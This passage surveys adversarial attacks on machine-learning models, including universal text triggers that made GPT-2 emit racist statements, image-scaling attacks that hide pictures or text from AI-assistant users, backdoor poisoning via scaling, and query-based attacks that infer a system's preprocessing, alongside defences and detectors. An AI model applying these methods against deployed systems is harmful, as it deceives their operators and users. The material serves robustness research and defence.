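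When the stickers were on a real stop sign, a classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions in a stationary test. In video from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The margin was sometimes small, and from one position the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

This result did not show that the stickers would fool a self-driving car. The team had trained its own classifier on 17 types of sign and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the average success rate fell to 70%. A car would also need a detector, a model that finds objects within a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on detectors, though Eykholt and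 colleagues soon announced an improved version that fooled one called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead put a sticker with faint dots on the camera, so the attacker did not have to touch the objects being filmed.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped any attempt to preserve the original object's appearance. Their attacker replaces part of the picture with a patch that can have any content. They designed the patch by averaging over its positions, sizes and rotations and over many background images. Like the universal perturbations of 2016, such a patch does not depend on the picture, so one person can design it and others can print it without knowing anything about machine learning.

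In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. They explained that a classifier has to give one label even if a picture shows several things, so it learns to detect the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, inserted at the same size, was much less effective.

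A patch built on four networks also worked against a fifth, but it had to be larger than in a white-box attack. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. Because the attack is confined to one region, defenders can remove it entirely by covering that region. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses systematic masking to guarantee the correct label for some images, whatever the patch contains, as long as the patch stays within an assumed size.

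### Photographs that nobody altered

Attackers may not need to change an image if they can choose which one to submit. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched photo websites for clear pictures that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which the network got 8,925 badly wrong. A filter for variety left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by eye. Repeating this for 200 kinds of object produced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs.

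A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on normal pictures of the same objects, and the researchers estimated that people reach about 90% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50's low score comes partly from how the images were selected, since the filter removed those that this type of network classified correctly. But DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, also scored about 2%.

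Many of the errors came from scenery, colour or texture. For example, networks had learned to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and could give the wrong answer when one appeared without the other. Pretraining on about ten times as much data raised accuracy to 11.41%, and a larger model of a newer type, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. An adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the ordinary one.

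These photographs fit the definition of an adversarial input only loosely, because nobody made them to cause errors. But Hendrycks and colleagues selected them for that purpose, and an attacker could do the same.

### Words

A small gradient step does not work on text as it does on an image, where a pixel value can go from 100 to 101. A language model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient indicates how to move that vector to lower the loss. But an attacker can only submit tokens from a fixed list, and a vector slightly away from the one for "film" does not correspond to any word. A small edit can also change the meaning, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence.

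*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph without changing the existing text or the correct answer. A program wrote each sentence by changing the names, numbers and other details in the question, inventing an answer and turning the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any statement that conflicted with the right answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in a particular Super Bowl. After the researchers added a sentence about a different quarterback's shirt number in a fictional "Champ Bowl", a leading system gave that man's name.

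Answers were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Across 16 published systems, the average fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when the attacker could try up to five sentences per question and keep the most damaging. When one sentence was chosen at random, which requires no access to the system, the average was about 47%. On four of the systems, ten-word strings that ignored grammar reduced the average to 6.7%. People's scores fell less, from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random sentence.

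Jia and Liang's sentences worked because the systems were insensitive to changes that should have mattered, and treated a sentence as an answer if it shared enough words with the question. This is almost the reverse of why small pixel perturbations work, which is that a model reacts to changes that should not matter. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reports that later benchmarks addressed the problem with more varied distracting sentences and questions that have no answer in the paragraph.

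Attackers can still use gradients on text if they use them to rank words. This is the idea behind HotFlip, a word-substitution method from 2018. Let e be the vector of the current word, e′ that of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the loss at e. The loss then changes by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

Suppose the current word has the vector e = (0.5, 0.2) and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is g = (4, −2). The estimated change in loss is −0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.8 for a replacement at (0.1, 0.3), and 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.0 for one at (0.6, 0.9). An attacker who wants a low loss for the chosen output would prefer the first. One gradient calculation is enough to score every word in the vocabulary. Because word vectors lie far apart, the scores are only estimates, so the attacker checks the best few candidates by running the model on them. An attacker who must preserve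 the meaning must also restrict the candidates to suitable synonyms.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this ranking to find triggers, short sequences that change a model's output when added to almost any text. They started with a meaningless sequence and replaced its tokens one after another to lower the average loss over many examples. Adding three words reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had excluded opinion words because allowing them would have made the task trivial.

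Some triggers exposed what a model had learned from flaws in its training data. In one task, a model classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one common negative word to second sentences that did follow made a model classify 99.43% of them as contradictions. That word was more strongly associated with contradictions in the training data than any other word. Triggers mostly failed to make a model classify a sentence as following from another, probably because the models relied on how many words the two sentences shared, and a fixed trigger can't overlap with every sentence.

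The same method worked on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A nonsensical trigger of six tokens led the smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. Wallace and colleagues had computed the trigger on that version, but it also worked on a model three times larger, which produced such statements 58% of the time. A reader would notice the gibberish, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes to updating each token separately. Later work generated whole triggers at once to make them more natural, and other attackers used characters that a reader can't see.

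### Sound

Digital audio is closer to an image than to text, because it consists of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. The output is harder to control, since a transcription system can produce a vast number of sentences. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. This system converts sound into 50 short frames per second and estimates which character the speaker is uttering in each. Many character sequences can spell the same phrase, because the system merges repeated characters and drops blanks. The training loss for such systems adds up the probabilities of all these sequences. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient of this loss with respect to the original waveform, working back through the network and the audio preprocessing.

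They measured the perturbation in decibels, comparing its peak with the recording's peak. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and every attempt produced exactly the chosen phrase. The perturbation averaged −31 decibels, so its peak was about 3% as high as the recording's. They compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make the system transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder perturbation of −20 decibels, or transcribe nothing while someone spoke.

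A refined version lowered the average to −38 decibels but was reliable only if the system turned the model's output into text by choosing the likeliest character in each frame. If the system compared whole phrases instead, the transcription was often close to the target but not identical. The attack also required full knowledge of the model and about an hour of computing per recording, and the researchers fed the files in directly rather than playing them through a loudspeaker.

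### The argument over imperceptibility

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against invisible perturbations, many citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would need to make their changes invisible. They sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit and looked for an example of each kind.

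| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that seems ordinary to a person | A disguise that must get past cameras and guards |
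| Content-constrained | Anything that delivers the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| None | Anything | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated match will put up with an odd border because they want to see the match. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever model the car uses. In many cases a less noticeable attack would help the attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which the attack had to be undetectable.

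They also shared the concern that a limit on ‖δ‖ₚ is a poor measure of what people notice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) illustrates this with two changes to ImageNet pictures that have the same size when p = 2. One is invisible, and the other changes what the picture shows. A model that ignores every change of this size will miss the second one.

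A defence that works within the perturbation limit may fail when an attacker exceeds it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network held up well against attacks within its ε, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries.

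Defences can help an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues less accurate on unaltered pictures, so such an attacker would need about 8 pictures on average to find an error, down from 21. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper that made this argument, partly disagreed with it. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models.

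Goodfellow also joined Carlini, Athalye and colleagues in writing the reply, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They agreed that the bound on ‖δ‖ₚ is "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but it is exact, so others can check a claim and prove it wrong. They also thought that a model which fails under small perturbations would almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, so the test is useful even if passing it proves little.

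They added that security is only one reason for such tests. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. The gap between models and people under small perturbations also shows that the two recognize objects differently, whether or not anyone exploits this.

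The experiments support using small perturbations to find weak models, but not to certify models as safe. Adversarial training did not help on ImageNet-A or protect the MNIST network from changes to the background. Researchers still study small perturbations in their own right, as in the theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Written labels and CLIP

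In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It converts an image and a text into vectors and measures how well they match. To use it as a classifier, a developer supplies a list of possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

Two months later, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a handwritten note could mislead CLIP. The model identified a Granny Smith apple with 85.6% confidence, but when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, it chose "iPod" with 99.7% confidence. The attacker needs only pen and paper and writing that is legible to the model, with no gradients or surrogate model.

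CLIP had read the "iPod" label correctly. Goh and colleagues found units in the network that responded to a thing in several forms, including photographs, drawings and its written name. One responded to a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. This helps CLIP match pictures with captions, because the words visible in a picture often name what it shows. But it also means that a written name can count as evidence for the object itself, and here the label outweighed the visible apple. Developers later used CLIP's image encoder in many vision-language models, where writing in an image can act as an instruction as well as a label.

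## Images that change when resized, 2019–2023

An image-scaling attack uses a picture that shows one thing at full size and something else once software has shrunk it. A person who opens the file therefore sees a different picture from the one the model classifies. The attack does not need the weakness that let the paper label on Goh and colleagues' apple mislead CLIP, which gave too much weight to the written word.

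### A sheep that becomes a wolf

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, such as 224 × 224 pixels for VGG19 or 299 × 299 for Inception v3, so the software around them resizes nearly every image users upload. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) pointed out that common resizing methods ignore many of the original pixels. The simplest method shrinks a 4 × 4 image to 2 × 2 by copying four of the sixteen pixels, so the other twelve can have any values without affecting the result.

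Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned this observation into an automatic attack. One of their images showed a sheep at 672 × 224 pixels. When Caffe, then a popular deep-learning framework, shrank it to 224 × 224 for a sample classifier, it became a picture of a wolf. The classifier labelled it "white wolf" with a score of 0.889, the same score it gave the original wolf picture.

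Such an attack has to meet two conditions. The resized image must match the attacker's target picture, and the full-size image must still look like the harmless source picture. Without the second condition, the attacker could simply submit the target. Let x be the source, z the target picture and t the resizing. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that brings the resized image within a small tolerance τ of the target:

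minimize ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖t(x + δ) − z‖∞ ≤ τ

All pixel values must also stay in their valid range. The model f does not appear in the formula. Because resizing is linear (each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels), the problem is convex, and standard software can find the best solution, which gradient attacks on neural networks are not guaranteed to do.

Xiao and colleagues' attack worked against the default resizing methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They then tried it on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, none of which disclosed how it resized pictures. Because only a few resizing methods and sizes are common, the researchers were able to infer the settings from the services' responses. They hid the same image of a sheep in each of 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of which were sheep or similar animals.

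Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. Microsoft's Azure returned a description and a list of tags, which included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the images. All four companies acknowledged the problem. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent began working on fixes, and Microsoft discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

The attack can fool a moderator into approving a harmless-looking picture that shrinks to something else, or an automatic filter into approving a forbidden picture that shrinks to something harmless. Lohn notes in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) that dissidents could use the second method to get pictures past automated censors. Other researchers have used scaling to hide poisoned training data, as in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*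 (2023), and later to hide text from users of AI assistants.

A black target is hard to hide in a white source because dark dots show up. If the original is only slightly larger than the resized image, there are too few unused pixels to preserve the source. Cropping, rotating or blurring the picture before resizing can also spoil the attack, unless the attacker knows about the earlier change and allows for it.

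### Why a few pixels decide the result

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the attack to how resizing methods sample a picture. To compute each output pixel, the resizer takes a weighted average over a small window of the original. The weights are called the kernel, and the kernel width σ is the number of original pixels the window spans in one direction. For the next output pixel, the resizer moves the window by the scaling ratio β, the original width divided by the new width. If β is larger than σ, the windows leave gaps, and the pixels in the gaps don't affect the result.

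For example, suppose a resizer with σ = 2 shrinks a row of nine pixels to two. It averages the third and fourth pixels to get one output pixel and copies the seventh to get the other. An attacker who controls those three pixels controls the whole output and can leave the other six as they were in the source picture.

In two dimensions, with h for horizontal and v for vertical, the share r of pixels that affect the result is at most

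r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

A resizer that shrinks an image by a factor of 4 in both directions uses 6.25% of the pixels if its kernel width σ is 1, 25% if σ is 2, and 100% if σ is 4. For a fixed kernel, the share falls with the square of the scaling factor, so a larger upload helps the attacker. A resizer with σ = 1 that shrinks a 4,000 × 3,000 phone photograph to 224 × 224 uses 50,176 of the 12 million pixels, or about 0.4%.

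The attacker can greatly change the pixels that the resizer uses, because they are far apart and a viewer's eye blends them with their neighbours. If the resizer uses one pixel in each 4 × 4 block and the attacker raises that pixel by 160 on a 0–255 scale, the model receives the full change, but the block's average brightness rises by only 10.

In signal processing, this effect is called aliasing. Recording a repeating pattern takes at least two samples per cycle. Fewer samples produce a false, coarser pattern, such as the shimmer of a striped shirt on video. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, in which the attacker chooses the false pattern.

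They then read the source code of three image libraries that machine-learning software commonly uses, and found these kernel widths:

| Library | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV 4.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | β |
| TensorFlow 1.14 | 1 | 2 | 4 | β |
| Pillow 6.0 | 1 | 2β | 4β | β |

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest pixel. Bilinear and bicubic scaling take weighted averages that favour pixels near the centre of the window, and area scaling takes a plain average. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear and bicubic windows stay the same size regardless of image size, but Pillow widens them in proportion to the downscaling ratio. At a ratio of 4, Pillow's bilinear window covers 8 by 8 pixels, so neighbouring windows overlap and nearly every pixel contributes to several output pixels. An attacker who alters a pixel to correct one part of the output therefore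 also changes the parts next to it.

### What viewers noticed

Quiring and colleagues tested both conditions on 600 source images from ImageNet, with scaling ratios from 2 to 10. They paired each with a random target image from a different class. They then gave the resized result to VGG19 and counted it as matching the target if the model's top five labels for the two images overlapped. The attack passed this test with all three libraries, though Pillow's bilinear scaling reduced the success rate to 87%.

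Thirty-six people judged whether the full-size images still looked like their sources. Each person saw three attack images from each of five ranges of scaling ratio and chose which of three classes they could see: the source's, the target's or an unrelated one. They could choose more than one. An attack image passed only if the viewer chose the source's class alone.

With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed when the downscaling ratio was above 5. At a ratio of 5, nearest-neighbour scaling uses at most 4% of the original pixels, bilinear 16% and bicubic 64%, though bicubic scaling gives most of its weight to the pixels nearest each sampling point. At lower ratios, the altered pixels are closer together and the target image becomes visible.

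With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the attacker could still produce the target after resizing, but had to change so much of the source that the viewers identified the hidden picture at full size every time. Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling offered no such protection, because its kernel width is 1 at every scaling ratio. The same attack on a classifier could therefore succeed or fail depending on the scaling method.

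### A correct answer about the wrong picture

An image-scaling attack makes t(x + δ) show a wolf, so even a perfectly accurate model would label it "wolf", whereas in a small-perturbation attack t(x + δ) still shows a dog and f misclassifies it. Adversarial training does not help against image scaling, because the model receives a different picture rather than a slightly altered one. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and its output size, and does not need the model's parameters, its training data or a surrogate model.

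Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured how well classifiers recognize the hidden pictures. He scaled 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, hid a second photograph of 299 × 299 pixels in each, and resized the results with TensorFlow's default settings. Inception v3 identified the hidden photograph 86.6% of the time, close to its 86.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs. It identified the visible one 0.2% of the time, no better than chance. A more accurate classifier would presumably have identified the hidden photograph more often.

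A model also makes the same mistakes on a hidden image as it does when shown that image directly. When Xiao and colleagues hid a picture of a cat in the sheep picture, the classifier's top label was "lynx", with a score of 0.13, the same label and score it gave the cat picture on its own.

The attacker must match the model's input size. Lohn also tried his images on VGG16, which takes 224 × 224 pixels, and the hidden photograph's label was never its first choice. Its accuracy on the visible photograph still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because scattered pixels of the hidden one ended up in the resized image. One of Lohn's files targeted two input sizes, showing a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 × 299 and a boat at 224 × 224.

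An attacker can add a small perturbation that exploits both the resizing step and the model, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz did in 2022. Unlike an attack on resizing alone, this attack depends on the model.

### Resizing that uses every pixel

The most direct defence is to use every pixel when shrinking the image. Area scaling does this by averaging all the pixels in each block with equal weight. The attacker then has to change the block's average, which is roughly what a viewer perceives from a distance, so it is hard to produce the target without visibly changing the full-size image. Suppose every pixel in a 4 × 4 block has the value 200 and the target needs 50. The attacker must lower the block's total by 150 × 16 = 2,400. Turning a pixel black lowers the total by 200, so the attacker would have to alter at least 12 of the 16 pixels.

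Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on area scaling. The first minimized the total change in each block, and the second altered as few pixels as possible by setting them to black or full brightness. Both always produced the target's label after resizing, but neither kept the source recognizable. The second attack still had to change about half the pixels in most images, and 28% in the most favourable cases.

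They also measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images in decibels. They considered two images a strong match above 25 decibels and the attack a failure below 15. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels. When the attacker could choose the source that most resembled the target, the averages rose to 16 and 12, but the target remained visible in every case.

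Pillow's wide kernels also resisted the attack. To make it less visible, the researchers allowed large changes to only two pixels per window and small changes to the rest. At scaling ratios between 4 and 5, this version never produced the target's label with bilinear scaling and did so for one image in 120 with bicubic scaling. That image showed obvious traces of the target.

These defences have drawbacks. Averaging over every pixel takes longer and blurs fine detail that a classifier may need. It also mixes the attacker's pixels into the result instead of removing them, so the classifier no longer gives the target's label but may still give a wrong one. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, add that changing the resizing method can cause compatibility problems in systems that rely on the existing behaviour of OpenCV or TensorFlow.

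Lohn measured some of these drawbacks for antialiasing, an option in many image libraries that widens the kernel when shrinking a picture. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about two percentage points, from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception v3, and could make resizing large pictures orders of magnitude slower. With antialiasing on, Inception v3 identified the visible photograph in 82.1% of the attack images and the hidden one in 0.3%.

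An operator could therefore stop the attack by changing one setting, but only if they knew it mattered. In October 2020, Lohn found that TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, while scikit-image had antialiasing turned on. PyTorch's standard image tools used Pillow and were less exposed, but developers who wanted more speed could switch to a version built on OpenCV.

### Repairing the picture first

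Operators who can't change the resizing method can repair the image before resizing it. They know the method and the output size, so they can work out which pixels will affect the result. Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that replaces each of these pixels with the median of the pixels around it. The filter leaves out any neighbours that the resizer will also use, since the attacker may have altered those too.

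A median is hard to manipulate because a few extreme values do not move it. The filter's window is twice the scaling ratio in width and height, so at a ratio of 4 it contains 64 pixels. A resizer with σ = 1 will use about 4 of them. To bring the median to a chosen value, the attacker would have to alter about half of the other 60 pixels in windows all over the picture.

The filter stopped every attack image that had previously met both conditions. Unlike area scaling, it also restored the source picture's label, in 99.6–100% of cases depending on the library and method. VGG19's prediction on unaltered pictures stayed the same 98.9–99.6% of the time, so the filter occasionally turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead of computing the median, restored the label in 88–98% of cases.

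The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio. In the researchers' tests, the filter took much longer than nearest-neighbour scaling but was still almost ten times faster than running VGG19 on the image, so it would add little to the total delay.

An adaptive attacker can alter the neighbours until their median equals the planted pixel. The filter resisted this until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. In a further test, human viewers identified the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases. Quiring and colleagues could not derive a general limit on what an attacker can achieve, because the number of changes needed depends on the two pictures and is smaller when they are already alike.

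Defences against image-scaling attacks fared much better than the preprocessing defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018. Those earlier defences tried to compensate for errors in a neural network that nobody could fully analyse. Resizing is a short, fixed calculation, so researchers could work out exactly which pixels affect the resized image and test the scaling defences against an attacker who knew everything about them.

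### Detecting the attack

Area scaling and the median filter stop an attack without revealing that it took place. An operator may need to detect attacks to find out who is sending such images, check a collection of training pictures, or protect a commercial system whose resizing code they can't change. Xiao and colleagues had suggested comparing the distribution of brightness values before and after resizing. On a scale where 1 means identical, an ordinary sheep picture scored 0.96 and the one with the hidden wolf scored 0.50. Erwin Quiring and Konrad Rieck then designed an attack that evaded this check.

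Kim and colleagues' detector, Decamouflage, runs three tests and takes a majority vote. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary picture comes back slightly blurred, while an attack image comes back as the hidden picture. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby, which tends to bring out the hidden picture. The third looks for repeating patterns by converting the picture into a sum of waves of different frequencies. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which appears as several bright peaks.

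The researchers chose Decamouflage's detection thresholds on one set of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images. Decamouflage classified 99.9% of the images correctly when the researchers set the thresholds using examples of the attack, and 99.8% when they used only ordinary images. Each of its three tests took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. The researchers argued that an attacker would struggle to evade all three at once, but they did not test this claim.

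Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison with more libraries and resizing methods. Decamouflage's peak-counting test, which had been 98.9% accurate in the original study, was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Counting peaks is unreliable because ordinary photographs can also have several. They also questioned why Kim and colleagues had found mean squared error suitable for comparing the pictures but not PSNR, since each can be calculated from the other, and suspected an overflow error in the earlier code.

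One detection method uses the image sizes before and after resizing, which the operator knows, to calculate where an attack's peaks must appear. Checking only those places detected every attack that replaced the whole picture, with no false alarms. A second method, which applies a median filter and measures how much the picture changes, was 99.8% accurate.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. The researchers used scaling to hide a black square of 225 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, a mark an attacker might use to poison training data. Their best frequency method was 89.8% accurate. The median-filter method did no better than guessing until they compared the picture piece by piece, which raised its accuracy to about 76%. The frequency method also falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary pictures, or more than 10,000 per million.

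The frequency methods failed against adaptive attacks. When the attacker added misleading peaks elsewhere, the accuracy of the best method fell from 100% to 61.9%, while 99.3% of the attack images still produced the intended result. The pictures lost some brightness and contrast, but their content remained clear. Quiring, Müller and Rieck expect the methods based on the median filter to work better against whole-picture attacks, because an attacker would have to defeat the filter itself. They recommend using both types of detection, along with a resizing method or filter that prevents the attack.

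### Raw camera data

All these attackers alter a finished picture, but a camera first has to produce that picture from raw sensor data, which usually contains one colour value per pixel. The camera's image signal processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, corrects brightness and colour, and compresses the result. Phan, Mannan and Heide attacked this stage in 2021, but assumed that the model received the picture without resizing. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) altered the raw data so that the camera would produce an ordinary-looking picture that turned into the target when resized.

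The attacker now has to work backwards through the camera's processing as well as the resizing. For simple processing, Li and Chen could compute the gradients directly. For OpenISP, an open-source processor with more complicated steps, they trained a neural network to imitate its output and used that network's gradients, much as other attackers use a surrogate classifier. They made 100 altered raw files this way, and the classifier VGG-16 gave every one the target's label after OpenISP and the resizer processed them.

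The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker. Li and Chen counted a picture as sufficiently similar if its average squared difference from the original was below 0.025, and did not report a test with human viewers. The changes to the raw data stayed below this limit for all five target pictures with nearest-neighbour scaling, but slightly exceeded it for two of the five with bicubic scaling. The attack also requires access to the raw data before the camera processes it, which is harder to get than permission to upload a file.

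Averaging or median filtering of the raw data reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the classifier still mislabelled some of the filtered pictures. Li and Chen attribute these errors to filter windows that contained both altered and unaltered values, which spread some of the attacker's changes into clean parts of the picture.

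## Attacking a whole system by queries, 2017–2023

An attacker trying to get a picture past a website's content filter usually has no access to the model's gradients and learns only whether the site accepted the picture. Attacks that use only this decision are called decision-based attacks. The site also decodes and resizes every picture before classifying it, so the attacker is attacking the whole system f(t(x)), often without accounting for t.

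### Starting from the wrong picture

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first method of this kind that worked on deep networks and ImageNet photographs. A typical gradient attack starts with the original picture and changes it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original. The starting picture can be random noise in an untargeted attack, or any picture that the model gives the attacker's chosen label in a targeted one.

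At each step the attacker changes the picture slightly at random, keeping its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly closer to the original. If the model still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new picture, and otherwise returns to the previous one. The picture moves along the boundary between the two labels and ends up close to the original. In one example, a photograph of a Dalmatian gradually became one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries a person could see no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it "Dalmatian".

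The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. But the Boundary Attack ran the model 1.2 million times per picture, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 runs and as many gradient calculations. An attacker who only wants an invisible change, not the smallest possible one, can stop much earlier.

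Because the Boundary Attack uses no gradients, gradient masking does not stop it. Defensive distillation defeated the fast gradient sign method on MNIST but raised the squared size of the Boundary Attack's perturbations only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognize brands and celebrities, using only the top label. They found adversarial versions of several pictures but did not report a success rate. Most of these pictures needed larger changes than those used against ImageNet networks, and some showed slight noise.

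Later methods reduced the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. HopSkipJump, from 2020, tests n random directions r₁ to rₙ around a point on the boundary. Let zᵢ be +1 if the model gives a wrong label after a small move in direction rᵢ, and −1 if it gives the right one. The average

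(1/n) · (z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₙrₙ)

then points roughly away from the region of the correct label, so the attacker gets an approximate gradient from labels alone.

Nearly all these experiments fed numbers directly to a model. A squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to less than a tenth of one step in an 8-bit image. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the image to one would probably round away most of the perturbation.

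### Queries that change nothing

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured how much preprocessing hinders these attacks. They placed common operations in front of a ResNet-18 classifier and ran HopSkipJump both as published and in a version that accounted for the operation. The table gives the average perturbation length, ‖δ‖₂, for untargeted attacks, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

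| Before the model | Attack ignores it | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

A simple calculation reproduces the figure of 16.5. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels uses only 4.8% of the pixels. An attack that doesn't know this spreads its changes evenly over all of them, and the length of an evenly spread perturbation grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The expected length is therefore

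3.6 × √(1,024² / 224²) ≈ 16.5

An attack that ignores preprocessing also wastes queries. Many different pictures x produce the same t(x), so when two queries differ only in ignored pixels, the attacker learns nothing from the second. In a targeted attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored preprocessing never caught up. Even the least efficient attack that allowed for preprocessing beat every attack that did not, so knowing t mattered more than choosing the best algorithm.

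An attacker who knows the resizing method can search for an adversarial image at the small size the model receives, then find a full-size image that shrinks to it. The second step is the same problem as an image-scaling attack, except that the small image differs only slightly from the original.

Operators seldom publish their preprocessing settings, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that these can be inferred from the labels a system returns. They guessed the settings and tested the guesses against those labels. Identifying the resizing took 49 queries on average when they considered only sizes and methods that several known models use. It took 632 when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, though the number varied widely. Identifying the JPEG quality took about 70. They ran these tests on models hosted by Hugging Face, where published settings let them check the answers.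 An attacker has to do this only once per system, whereas a single adversarial image can take thousands of queries. Researchers later inferred another such setting, the patch size of a vision-language model.

Real systems often apply several preprocessing operations in a row, and when an attack allowed for them, these sequences kept more of their protection than single operations did. For one targeted attack, the average perturbation was 19.1 on the model alone. With resizing, cropping and JPEG compression applied first, the average was 283 when the attack ignored these steps and 154 when it allowed for them.

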